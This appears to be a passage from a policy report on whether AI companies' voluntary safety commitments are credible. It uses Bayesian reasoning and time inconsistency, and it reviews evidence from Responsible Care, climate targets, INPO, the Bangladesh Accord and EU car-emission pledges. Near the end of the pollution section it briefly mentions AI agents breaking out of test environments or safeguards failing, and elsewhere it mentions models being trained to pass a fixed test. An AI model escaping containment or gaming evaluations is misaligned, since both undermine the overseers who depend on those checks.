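Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, makes this kind of reasoning exact. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a company's promise is sincere. Suppose also that sincere companies deliver by the promised date 90% of the time and insincere ones 30% of the time, perhaps because delivery sometimes suits them anyway. If the company delivers,

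probability of sincerity = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.45/0.60 = 75%.

If the company misses the date, the probability that it is sincere is 0.05/0.40, or 12.5%. In a group of 100 companies, half of them sincere, 60 would deliver on time, including 45 sincere ones. Only five of the 40 that missed the date would be sincere.

A miss moves the estimate further than a delivery does because sincere companies seldom miss. Delivery multiplies the odds of sincerity by three, while a miss divides them by seven. If the results of successive promises are independent, the probability of sincerity is 90% for a company that delivers twice and 30% for one that delivers once and then misses.

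If a commitment has no deadline, a sincere company might have a 10% chance of delivering in any given year, since other work always seems more urgent, and an insincere one might have a 5% chance. If the probability of sincerity starts at 50%, it falls only to 49% after one year without delivery and to 43% after five.

The same arithmetic applies to signing. If 95% of both sincere and insincere companies sign, a signature leaves the estimate at 50%. A refusal is hard to interpret, because companies that take their word seriously might refuse a promise they doubt they can keep, while careless ones sign anything. If sincere companies refused 10% of the time and insincere ones 5%, a refusal would raise the probability of sincerity to 67%.

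A strong sanction can make a promise much more credible while making delivery weaker evidence of sincerity. Suppose a heavy fine makes insincere companies deliver 85% of the time. The probability of delivery then rises from 60% to 87.5%, but delivery raises the probability of sincerity only to 51%, because nearly all companies deliver. An alliance that wants to protect the public should accept this trade-off, since the public benefits from the testing whatever the company's motives.

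### What an objective adds to a date

A deadline is of little use if nobody can tell whether the company met it. Almost any company could claim to have made "meaningful progress on safety" by June 2027, so the claim would reveal as little as a signature. Several objectives in the White House commitments of 2023 were similarly hard to check. One of the eight commitments listed in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) is to prioritise progress on society's greatest challenges. The researchers had to translate the commitments into 30 more concrete indicators before they could grade the companies. These indicators are useful, but a company with a poor grade can object that it never agreed to them.

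Even a dated and specific target can mislead, because a company might promise something it was going to do anyway. If insincere companies meet an easy target 85% of the time, meeting it raises the probability that a company is sincere only to 51%. The same is true under a heavy fine, but the public gains nothing from an easy target. Outsiders should therefore ask what the company was already doing when it made the promise.

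Companies can also meet a target in form only, for example by publishing a safety framework with no limits in it. Suppose that 30% of insincere companies produce a real framework and another 50% produce a hollow one. To an outsider who can't tell the difference, 80% of them appear to deliver, so delivery moves the estimated chance that a company is sincere only to 53%. A competent outside reviewer who exposes the hollow frameworks brings the estimate back to the original 75%.

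Finally, a company can postpone a deadline before it arrives. If it announces in May that its June target has moved to December, it technically hasn't missed the target. If every company that was going to miss a deadline postponed it instead, a postponement would be as bad a sign as a miss. Some postponements have good reasons, such as finding that a planned test doesn't work, and a company can make that explanation more believable by publishing the failed test and any other work it has finished. Either way, outsiders should keep a record of the original date, as researchers do when they track the outcomes of companies' climate targets.

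### How an honest plan comes apart

Missing a deadline does not prove that a company was lying when it made the promise. The promise may have been time-inconsistent, meaning that it was the best plan to announce but no longer the best one to follow when the time came, even though nobody's goals had changed. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of houses on a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody built there, so it announces that it will not pay for flood defences. Once the houses exist, however, protecting them is the best thing to do. People foresee this and build anyway. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2004) on Kydland and Prescott's work explains that the problem arises even when policymakers want exactly what citizens want.

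An AI company is in a similar position if it is rewarded for a promise before it has to keep it. Suppose a promise to delay dangerous models gains the company 4 points now, because officials drop a proposed law and safety researchers agree to work there. Next year, the company will lose 3 points if it keeps the promise, or 1 point in reputation if it breaks it. Today the company would gladly promise and deliver, for a net gain of 1 point. But next year it will already have its 4 points, and it will lose less by breaking the promise than by keeping it. If outsiders foresee this, they won't believe the promise, and the company will gain nothing.

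The company could solve its problem by depositing 2.5 points with a third party and forfeiting them if it breaks the promise. Breaking the promise would then lose the company 3.5 points, so it would keep the promise and outsiders could believe it. A sincere company should want to be bound this way, which makes reluctance to accept any penalty somewhat suspicious.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that even companies that sincerely want safety cannot credibly promise it without external enforcement, because shareholders may press them to cut corners. That is too strong as a general rule, since the prospect of future cooperation can sometimes give companies enough reason to keep a promise. But competition increases the temptation to cut corners, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) observes.

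When companies are strongly tempted to break a promise, keeping it is stronger evidence of sincerity than breaking it is of insincerity. If sincere companies keep such a promise half the time and insincere ones 10% of the time, an outsider who starts with a 50% estimate that a company is sincere should raise it to 83% if the company delivers, but lower it only to 36% if it doesn't.

Several devices can help a company resist later temptation:

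- **Money at stake.** A deposit works only if it is large enough. The 2.5 points in the example would not stop a company from releasing a model worth 50. Companies may also fear paying for restraint that their rivals don't share. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), which is mainly about future AI agents, discusses commitments that apply only so long as others make the same ones.
- **Delegated control.** Governments in New Zealand, Sweden, Britain and elsewhere gave decisions about interest rates to independent central banks, which gain less from a burst of inflation before an election. An AI company could similarly let a safety board decide on releases. If the chief executive can replace the board, though, little has changed.
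- **Contracts.** A customer that has paid for a safety audit can sue if it doesn't take place. *Conditional Recall* (2025), a paper on commitment devices, points to two familiar weaknesses of contracts: they leave cases out, and they cost a lot to enforce. Both matter here, because nobody can list every dangerous ability of a model that doesn't exist yet.
- **Access for outsiders.** Embedded evaluators make the cost of a breach in reputation more certain, provided that the company can't stop them from publishing or send them away when they find something embarrassing.

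All of these devices can bind a company to a bad plan. The fixed rules that Kydland and Prescott argued for have the same drawback, because they limit how policymakers can respond to unexpected events. One remedy is to state in the promise when it applies. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) describes promises of this form. For example, if a model can guide a novice through building a chemical or biological weapon, then the company must have certain safeguards in place before releasing it. The promise doesn't restrict the company until a model has that ability.

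### The case for starting vague

Many people who negotiate agreements would object to demanding all this at the outset, before the companies have started working together. Rivals with different businesses may be unable to agree on anything precise. A strict rule on releasing models for anyone to download might have kept Meta out of the 2023 White House agreement, and a rule that binds only the companies that already follow it achieves little. A looser text gets the reluctant companies to join, and once they are used to working together, others can press them for more.

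Precise commitments can also do harm when people know too little about what works. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds limited evidence on how well leading developers' voluntary safety measures work over the long term. An alliance that fixed one test as its standard for five years might pick a poor one, and members would have a reason to train their models to pass it. Karnofsky hopes that companies will reach a mature framework sooner by experimenting with early voluntary commitments and learning from them. The Carnegie Endowment piece presents these early efforts as steps towards a "robust, enforceable system".

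Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk and fully verifiable disclosure as two ends of a continuum, and vague promises may fall between them. If a company publicly promises to take safety seriously and then doesn't, journalists and its own employees can quote the promise. This may restrain the company a little, even though nobody could prove a breach.

The argument about reluctant members is the most persuasive of these, and Crawford and Sobel's model supports it, since imprecise language may be all that companies with diverging interests can honestly offer. The argument from ignorance is weaker, because an alliance that doesn't know where to set a danger threshold can still promise to publish a draft by March, invite outside criticism and adopt a revised version by September.

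Companies have less reason to accept a stricter promise once a vague one has brought them what they wanted, a problem known as time inconsistency. Vague agreements sometimes become firmer, as the White House Accord did when officials added dates, but in that case the government, and not just the signatories, applied the pressure. A vague first promise is therefore much easier to defend if it includes a date for replacing it with a precise one. Until that replacement is made, outsiders have no good reason to reward the companies as if they had already delivered.

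### Six questions to ask of a promise

The Frontier Model Forum's July 2023 promise to set up an advisory board is a good test case because it was more specific than most.

1. *Who has to act?* The four founding companies. They made the promise together, however, so each could blame the others for a delay.
2. *What will they do?* Set up an advisory board to help guide the Forum's strategy.
3. *By when?* "Over the coming months", which is better than no date but leaves room to argue about when the promise became overdue.
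4. *Measured how?* Outsiders can see whether a board exists. The founders set no minimum for its independence or powers, so a board of friendly advisers would have counted.
5. *Checked by whom?* Nobody in particular, although anyone can look for the board in the Forum's annual reports.
6. *With what consequence if they fail?* None that the founders announced.

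## Statistical studies of voluntary programmes in other industries

How strong a promise looks on paper does not always predict whether a company will keep it. AI industry alliances are too few and too young for anyone to say how often it does. Older industries offer more data. Much of it is about pollution, because large American factories have had to report their toxic emissions to the government since 1987. Researchers have used these records to ask whether companies in voluntary programmes behave better than companies outside them.

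### What would have happened anyway

Suppose the plants in a voluntary programme cut their average pollution from 100 tonnes a year to 80 over five years. The programme's effect is the difference between 80 and what the same plants would have emitted if they had stayed out. Nobody can observe that second number, called the counterfactual, so researchers estimate it from similar plants that didn't join. If the average at those plants fell from 100 to 90, the programme appears to have cut pollution by 10 tonnes a year per plant.

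This estimate could be wrong in either direction, because companies choose whether to join. The members may have already ordered cleaner equipment that would have brought them down to 80 without the programme, in which case the programme had no effect. Or they may have joined because their plants were unusually hard to clean up and they wanted help. If they would otherwise have stayed at 100, the programme removed 20 tonnes, twice the estimate. This kind of error is called selection bias.

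Whole industries also self-select into voluntary programmes. Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that citizens and governments distrust or consider inherently unsafe. Comparing chemical makers, which have a code, with bakeries, which don't, would make codes look bad, so the better studies compare members and non-members within one industry.

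### Responsible Care's first decade

The American chemical industry's main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, launched Responsible Care in October 1989, five years after the Bhopal accident. According to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the share of people with a favorable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The association made the programme a condition of membership for its roughly 180 companies, which produced most of the industry's output.

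Responsible Care's codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no pollution targets. A company could have satisfied the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. Members moved at their own pace and graded their own progress once a year. The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Responsible Care is therefore a fairly good test of what a promise achieves without a common objective, a deadline, verification or sanctions that are actually used.

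King and Lenox published the first large test in 2000. They followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, weighting each chemical by its toxicity. They then compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of the same size in the same branch of the industry.

Companies were more likely to belong to Responsible Care if they polluted heavily for their sector, were large, or had well-known names. Between 1990 and 1996, members also improved more slowly than non-members, relative to their peers. The gap in any one year was small, about a ninth of the standard deviation in companies' yearly improvement, but statistically significant.

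King and Lenox also ran a version of the analysis that, in effect, compared companies with themselves before and after they joined or left. The estimated gap was somewhat larger in this version, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero because few companies had changed their status. The data therefore provide no evidence that membership helped and only weak evidence that it hurt.

After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by only about 2. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care might have helped non-members more than members by drawing outsiders' attention to the companies that hadn't joined. If so, comparing members with non-members counts a benefit of the programme as evidence against it. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than non-members, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

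Drawing on this work and on research with Nash, Lenox later sorted companies into leaders, which join a programme and improve; laggards, which join but don't improve; loners, which improve without joining; and free riders, which do neither. In the chemical industry, the free riders tended to be small companies or ones that made few chemicals, and the laggards tended to be heavily polluting companies in heavily polluting branches. A programme's average effect mixes leaders with laggards, so some members may have kept their word even if the average is zero. But in that case outsiders can learn very little about a company from its membership alone.

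### More pollution, fewer accidents

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to remove the selection bias from King and Lenox's comparison. They used instruments, which are factors that make a company more likely to join Responsible Care but have no direct effect on pollution at the plant being studied. For example, if officials in New Jersey press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there, Dow may find it cheaper or more useful to join. Its plant in Louisiana then joins the programme for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. Another instrument was whether a company had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed.

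An early version of the study covered 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001. Its main estimate was inconclusive, with a 95% confidence interval running from a 2% cut in pollution per employee to a 12% increase. The final version, published in 2013, covered 3,278 plants over the same years and found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so the increase offset nearly four years of reductions.

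The size of the increase depends on the data and method, and the instruments could be invalid if Dow used what it learned in New Jersey to clean up its Louisiana plants. But both versions make a worthwhile reduction unlikely. One possible explanation for the increase is moral hazard, in which membership makes companies careless.

The same two economists got a very different result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year. This was a 69.3% reduction, which implies a starting rate of about 4.3 accidents per 100 plants. They also used a simpler method, matching members with non-members that had similar observable characteristics, and found a reduction of only 0.66 accidents, or about 15% of the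 same starting rate.

The true effect could lie anywhere in that wide range, or outside it. The estimated reduction in accidents involving process safety or breaches of the programme's codes was 5.75 per 100 plants. This is oddly larger than the figure for all accidents, which suggests that none of these numbers is exact. Still, both methods estimate that the programme reduced accidents, and even the smaller estimate implies savings of $180 million a year.

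The most plausible reason the programme cut accidents but not pollution is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, whereas most of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people. Companies that want to avoid accidents can benefit from sharing safety methods even without enforcement.

AI safety promises probably divide in a similar way. A developer loses a valuable asset if thieves steal its model, so it has good reason to adopt its rivals' security practices. If a customer uses the model to make a weapon, most of the victims will be people with no connection to the developer. Voluntary cooperation is therefore more likely to work against theft than against this kind of misuse, unless the law makes the developer pay for harm to others.

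### What outside certification added

In 2002 the chemical industry answered its critics by saying that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new compulsory security programme included third-party verification (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). From 2005 the American Chemistry Council also required every member to have its management system certified by independent auditors. Companies had until the end of 2007 to complete the audits and had to renew their certificates every three years.

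*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) tested whether this certification requirement reduced emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010, and found no statistically discernible effect. The study used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change among non-members from the change among members to remove any industry-wide trend. For example, if members' emissions had fallen by 30% after 2005 and non-members' by 25%, the method would attribute a reduction of 5 percentage points to certification.

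Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, used a similar method on 1,136 facilities over the same years and found that certification didn't significantly change the likelihood or severity of accidents either.

These results are discouraging for anyone who hopes that outside checks will strengthen a weak promise, but it matters a lot what the auditors were checking. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), a preliminary draft of the emissions study, explains that the certificate required a company to have a system for setting and reviewing its environmental goals, not to reach any particular level of emissions. A company with modest goals could therefore pass. The programme also had less left to add by then, because government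 rules covered 75% of its original activities in 2002, compared with 13% in 1988.

Audits of management systems seem to have worked elsewhere, so that can't be the whole explanation. Responsible Care modelled its certification on ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. In the draft, Vidovic and colleagues reviewed research on that standard and judged two studies the most systematic. Both found that certified plants cut their emissions more than uncertified ones, although another study had found no link between certification and lower emissions. According to the Tuck School of Business, Andrew King also concluded that the more successful voluntary programmes often use third parties to check compliance.

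Verification may therefore help an AI alliance, but probably not much if auditors only confirm that a company has procedures. The outside audits in the White House Accord could become this kind of certification unless the auditors also examine what the models can do and whether the safeguards work.

### The 33/50 programme

Responsible Care had no numerical targets or deadlines, but the 33/50 programme, run by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in the same period, had both. In 1991 the EPA invited companies to help cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by the end of 1992 and by 50% by the end of 1995.

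Researchers have disagreed about whether the programme worked. Innes and Sam (2008) report in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions* that a 1999 study found the programme led to significant reductions, but that Vidovic and Khanna (2007) argued the effect disappears after accounting for changes over time that affected all companies. Innes and Sam's own results favoured the programme, while a 2006 study found it ineffective.

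If, for example, every company in an industry cuts its emissions by 8% a year because of new laws and cheaper technology, emissions will fall by about 44% in seven years without any programme. A company that joins a programme halfway through will appear to have kept most of a promise to halve its emissions. Choosing 1988 as the starting point made this problem worse, because companies got credit towards the goal for cuts they had made before the programme began.

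The 33/50 programme shows that outsiders can check whether a promise with a number and a date was kept, yet still be unable to measure its effect. They could see how far emissions had fallen, but not how much of the fall the promise had caused.

### When legal pressure helps

Governments can influence what companies gain by joining a voluntary programme. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) describe a Mexican programme in which companies that earn a certificate for being clean can effectively delay inspections and possible fines. In Japan and Europe, regulators can threaten stricter rules to encourage companies to adopt a programme. The 33/50 programme offered much less of either incentive.

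*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examines which American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 followed through on commitments to regulate themselves. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators were closely watching them and their competitors, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to keep their commitments.

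The findings about threats and surveillance can both be true, though they may seem to contradict each other. A company that makes a promise under threat from an official may want only to end the threat, and making the promise is enough to do that. Regular inspections continue after the promise, so they give the company a continuing reason to keep it. This suggests that a permanent inspectorate would do more for a voluntary AI agreement than brief political pressure before the signing.

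The finding about poor records is discouraging for alliances that hope to reform their worst members. It also helps outsiders predict whether a company will keep a new pledge, since its compliance with existing law is often easier to observe than its compliance with the pledge. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace ordinary enforcement. However, their evidence comes from facilities that already had to obey a detailed law, whereas frontier AI developers face far fewer specific rules that inspectors could enforce.

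### Climate targets that fell due in 2020

Few researchers have followed large numbers of corporate promises to their deadlines. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) tracked 1,041 companies that had promised to reduce their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. The companies reported their targets and progress to CDP, which collects environmental data from businesses. The study included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of a company's direct emissions or its emissions from purchased energy. The average target was a cut of about 24%.

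| Outcome by 2021 | Companies | Share | Companies whose outcome the press covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met the target | 633 | 60.8% | 48 |
| Missed the target | 88 | 8.5% | 3 |
| Stopped reporting on the target | 320 | 30.7% | 0 |

Far more companies dropped a climate target than admitted to CDP that they had missed one. Finnair, for example, had removed its 2020 target from its financial statements by 2020 and replaced it with targets for 2025 and 2045, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025).

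Some companies dropped a target because they had adopted a more ambitious one, so a disappearance isn't always a failure. Jiang and colleagues looked at companies that had promised to cut total emissions, rather than emissions per unit of output, and found that 63.2% of those that dropped the target would have missed it, judging by their disclosed emissions. If the same share applied to all 320 companies that dropped targets, about 290 of the 1,041 companies (28%) fell short, about 70% of them silently. The pandemic explains few of the disappearances, since only 15% happened in 2020.

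Companies that missed their targets faced almost no visible consequences. The study found no significant reaction in share prices in the days around the news, and no significant change in press sentiment, environmental ratings or shareholder proposals afterwards. Announcing a target had improved companies' press sentiment and environmental ratings, though not their share prices. A company could therefore benefit from announcing a target and keep that benefit after missing it. This is the time-inconsistency problem again, except that the public kept rewarding promises that companies had little reason to keep.

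The press often relied on what the companies told it. The researchers found 78 sustainability reports from companies that had missed targets, and only 26 of the reports acknowledged the failure. The three failures that reached the press, at FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear, were all among those 26. Articles about FedEx and Kraft Heinz mentioned the missed target in their headlines. Between the day before publication and ten days after it, FedEx's shares did about 4% worse than expected and Kraft Heinz's about 6% worse. Two companies are too few to show that the articles caused the losses. If they did, companies that admitted their failures lost market value over them, while others hid theirs.

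Jiang and colleagues also found that companies in countries with freer presses were less likely to miss or drop their targets. But companies in countries with carbon pricing or compulsory environmental disclosure were less likely to meet their targets, mainly because they dropped more of them. Stronger pressure may make companies more tempted to drop a target than to miss it in public. Or, because companies report their own results, those in less regulated countries may be claiming success more freely. Either way, a rule that penalises missed targets needs to treat dropped targets as missed, unless the company still publishes its result against the original target.

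These figures don't show that targets cause companies to reduce emissions. The 61% that met their targets might have made the same cuts without them, and companies with 2020 targets already had better environmental records than others that reported to CDP. The study is much better evidence of what happens to targets after companies announce them.

Promises about the distant future are even harder to judge. Dietz and Hastreiter (2026) point out that corporate net-zero targets are highly visible but hard to verify in the near term, so some companies may adopt them purely as symbols. Outsiders have similar trouble judging a company's promise of safe superintelligence if it sets no earlier milestones.

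### From pollution to rare disasters

Pollution is well suited to statistical study because plants emit it every day, the government requires companies to report it, and there are thousands of plants to compare. King and Lenox thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. They measured emissions rather than accidents partly because accidents are too rare to indicate much about a company's performance.

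Severe AI accidents would be rarer still, and there are far fewer companies to compare. Suppose ten frontier developers each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster in any given year, and an alliance would halve that chance if it worked. The chance of ten years passing without a disaster would be about 61% if the alliance worked and 37% if it didn't. An outsider who was initially 50% confident that it worked should therefore be only 62% confident after a decade without a disaster. A single disaster wouldn't settle the question either, since one could easily happen whether or not the alliance worked.

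Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in other concentrated industries almost all companies tend to adopt a voluntary programme at the same time, which makes its effect hard to identify. The same problem would arise if every leading AI developer joined the same alliance, because there would be no non-members among them to compare with.

Averages can also mislead because a single careless company can account for most of the risk of a disaster, whereas one careless plant among many usually makes only a modest difference to total pollution. Suppose nine of the ten developers cut their yearly chance of a disaster from 1% to 0.5%, but the tenth relies on the alliance's good name and lets its own rise to 10%. The expected number of disasters would then go up by almost half. An evaluation of an AI alliance should therefore focus mainly on its worst member, whereas most of the chemical studies estimate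 an average effect.

The evidence from pollution transfers better to the everyday work that safety promises require, such as testing models and publishing results. AI companies can neglect this work for years without any visible disaster, much as chemical companies can neglect routine emissions, so they too can sign up and do little. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's accident study offers a way to learn about more serious harms without waiting for another Bhopal, because smaller accidents happened often enough to count. AI developers could likewise report every case in which an agent breaks out of a test environment or a safeguard fails, along with how much they used and tested their models. Without the figures on use and testing, the companies that looked hardest for problems would appear the most dangerous.

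## Nuclear operators, garment brands, car makers, banks and stockbrokers compared

Case histories can show how an alliance worked and what happened when a member fell short, even where statistics are of little help. Nuclear operators, garment brands, car makers, banks and stockbrokers are useful to compare because their promises differed so much in how precise they were, who checked them and the consequences of breaking them.

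### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission called for stricter government standards and told the industry to also set and police its own. In December 1979, two months after the commission reported, the companies that ran America's reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) describes how each company had kept to itself until then. The companies learned from the accident that the public would blame all of them for the next one, which is what the book's title refers to.

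INPO's mission was to promote the highest levels of safety and reliability, with no numerical target or deadline. Its main tool was an inspection of each site every two years, which the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling described in 2011, when it was considering INPO as a model for the oil industry. A team of about 20 people spent five to six weeks on each inspection, including two weeks at the plant. About a third of them were permanent inspectors, another third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest worked at other companies' plants and joined for that inspection only.

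INPO then gave the site a grade from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president met privately with the chief executives of all 26 companies and told them every site's grade. About 40% of sites got a 1, and 10% to 15% got a 3 or 4. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain the result to the others at the meeting. A 5 meant the plant had to shut down, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.

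Bad grades also cost money. Plant owners insure their property through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by its customers. NEIL looks at INPO's grades and charges safer sites lower premiums. No owner has ever left INPO, and one that did would have to show NEIL that it had arranged equally good oversight, and could lose its insurance.

INPO established its authority at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania. From December 1984 onwards, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems there, including employees asleep on the job. INPO wrote letters and scheduled extra inspections, but the owner, Philadelphia Electric, didn't do enough to satisfy it. The government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) eventually ordered the plant to shut down. When the company submitted a restart plan, a panel convened by INPO condemned it, and in 1988 several top executives lost their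 jobs.

INPO had complained for years before the NRC's order forced the company to act. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, emphasizes that the NRC can revoke a plant's license when pressure from other companies fails, and cites researchers who argue that the industry keeps policing itself partly because it fears stricter regulation. If INPO finds a breach of federal rules that a company hasn't reported, it makes sure the NRC learns of it.

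The companies' interests were unusually well aligned. Most of them sold electricity in their own regions and didn't compete for customers, so they lost little by sharing safety methods. Safety was also profitable, because a plant that avoids emergency shutdowns sells more power. A year after the accident, American reactors were running about 60% of the time, and by 2010 they had been running more than 90% of the time for three years, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). INPO's own chapter in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) reports that industrial accidents and workers' exposure to radiation are near record lows.

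It is uncertain how much of this improvement INPO caused. Every operator joined, so there were no non-members to compare them with, and the NRC was regulating the same plants throughout. The oil spill commission concluded only that INPO appeared to have helped. It also noted that the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, had criticized some inspections as too lenient and asked whether inspectors could be impartial when the industry paid them. Outsiders can't easily settle that dispute, because INPO keeps each plant's results secret. INPO argues that plant staff speak more frankly when they know their words will stay private.

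INPO is now struggling to attract newcomers. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reported that only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot program for new reactors had joined INPO's program for reactor suppliers, though several others said they might join later. The NRC's chair has cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify plans for fewer government inspections. If fear of the regulator helped build that culture, cutting inspections could weaken it.

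### Two safety programmes in Bangladesh's garment factories

In 2010 a fire at a Bangladeshi factory that supplied Gap and other Western brands killed 29 workers. In response, labor groups proposed a binding contract requiring brands to find and fix dangers at their suppliers. PVH, the owner of Calvin Klein, was the first to sign, according to Partners for Dignity & Rights' *Accord on Fire and Building* (2020). Most brands acted only after April 2013, when the Rana Plaza factory building collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people.

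About 220 brands, mostly European, then signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, while others, mainly North American, joined the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety (Devex, *5 years after Rana Plaza, worker safety has improved*). Trade unions also signed the Accord and had seats on its governing body, whereas companies controlled the Alliance. If a brand broke its promises under the Accord, the unions could take it to binding arbitration, in which a private tribunal issues a decision that courts will enforce.

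Other companies owned the factories, so both groups relied on their power as customers to get repairs made. The Accord's members had to stop buying from any supplier that refused to make its building safe, so an uncooperative factory could lose dozens of customers at once. By 2018, the Accord had cut off 109 factories, which could apply to return after 18 months if they had made the repairs.

*Binding Power* (Anner, 2018) reported that the Accord had identified 131,953 serious fire, electrical and structural hazards at 1,621 factories and verified the repair of 97,235 of them, or 74%. This was an average of about 60 of 81 hazards per factory. The same year, the Alliance's head said that about half of its 666 factories had made their repairs.

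These figures don't show that the Accord did better, because one counts hazards and the other counts factories. A factory that has fixed 79 of its 81 hazards counts as 79 successes on the first measure and may count as a failure on the second. Even with identical measures, the comparison would have selection bias, since brands chose which group to join and bought from different suppliers. Anner credits the Accord's progress to its legal force, the unions' role and the duty to drop unsafe suppliers. That is plausible, but the Alliance also got many repairs done without giving unions the same power, which suggests that the threat of losing customers led to many of the repairs in both programmes.

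The brands had similar interests, since none wanted its label photographed in the rubble of another factory. The factory owners had more reason to resist. NYU Stern (2017) reported a complaint that nobody had to help factories that couldn't afford their repairs, and Anner describes buyers squeezing their suppliers while demanding safer buildings. Coverage was also limited. An estimate in ISHN's *Bangladesh blowback* put 1,800 factories under the Accord and 500 under the Alliance, leaving another 2,200 to government inspectors.

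Both programmes were due to end in June 2018 (Hepburn 2017), and many repairs were still unfinished by then. The Accord's members agreed to successors in 2018, 2021 and 2023, and the last is also a legally binding contract between brands and unions. The inspectors now publish quarterly progress reports, according to the International Accord's *Bangladesh factories*. Outsiders can therefore follow these repairs much more closely than they can follow INPO's inspections.

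### The car makers' promise on carbon dioxide

In 1998 the European car makers' association, ACEA, promised that by 2008 the average new car its members sold in the European Union would emit no more than 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometer, 25% less than the 1995 level of 186 grams. The Japanese and Korean associations promised to reach the same figure by 2009. The three associations' members sold about 90% of the EU's new vehicles, according to DieselNet's *EU* page on the agreements. IEMA's *Carmakers under pressure to speed up CO2 cuts* (2005) reported that they made the promise to avoid legislation.

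On paper, this was one of the strongest voluntary commitments any industry had made. It set a numerical target and a deadline, the companies had agreed on an official measurement method, and the European Commission published a report on their progress every year. But the target applied to each association as a whole, and the ICCT, a clean transport research organization, points out that nothing bound the members to divide the work in any particular way.

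This encouraged free riding. Suppose an association has ten members of equal size, all starting at 186 grams, and nine of them reach 140. If the tenth does nothing, the average will be 144.6 grams. The tenth company saves the entire cost of redesigning its cars, and the public blames all ten for missing the target. Some members also had less reason to try, since companies that specialized in large, powerful cars had to change their products more than those that sold small cars.

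By 2003 the average new car emitted about 164 grams, almost 12% less than in 1995. To reach 140 grams by 2008, the car makers would have had to cut emissions by more than 3% a year. The ICCT found that yearly cuts between 1998 and 2006 ranged from 0.6% to 2.2%. According to Transport & Environment's *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009), it was clear by 2006 that the car makers would miss the target, and this failure inspired legally binding limits. The Commission announced in 2007 that it would propose such limits, and the EU adopted them in April 2009 as *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009*.

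Because they missed the target, the car makers eventually got the law they had wanted to avoid. But the threat of that law was a poor deterrent because it was years away and applied to the whole industry. Even a company that cut its emissions on schedule would face the new law.

The promise was still more useful than a vague one would have been, because its numerical target and yearly check let officials see that it was failing and start work on a law before the deadline. The limits in that law may also have worked better than the promise. The ICCT says they made a significant difference. Transport & Environment reported that car makers were already launching more efficient models in 2008 in anticipation of the law, although record oil prices and new taxes also gave them reasons to.

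### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance began in April 2021 as part of a United Nations programme on sustainable finance, rather than in response to any single disaster. Its members promised to bring the emissions financed by their loans and investments to net zero by 2050. At its peak the alliance had nearly 150 banks with more than 40% of the world's banking assets, according to Mexico Business News' *UN-Backed Net-Zero Banking Alliance Shuts Down* (2025).

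The banks shared guidance, but each developed its own strategy and targets. UNEP FI, the UN programme that hosted the alliance, counts more than 500 targets for lending to particular industries. The number of targets doesn't measure how much pollution the banks prevented. The final deadline was nearly three decades away.

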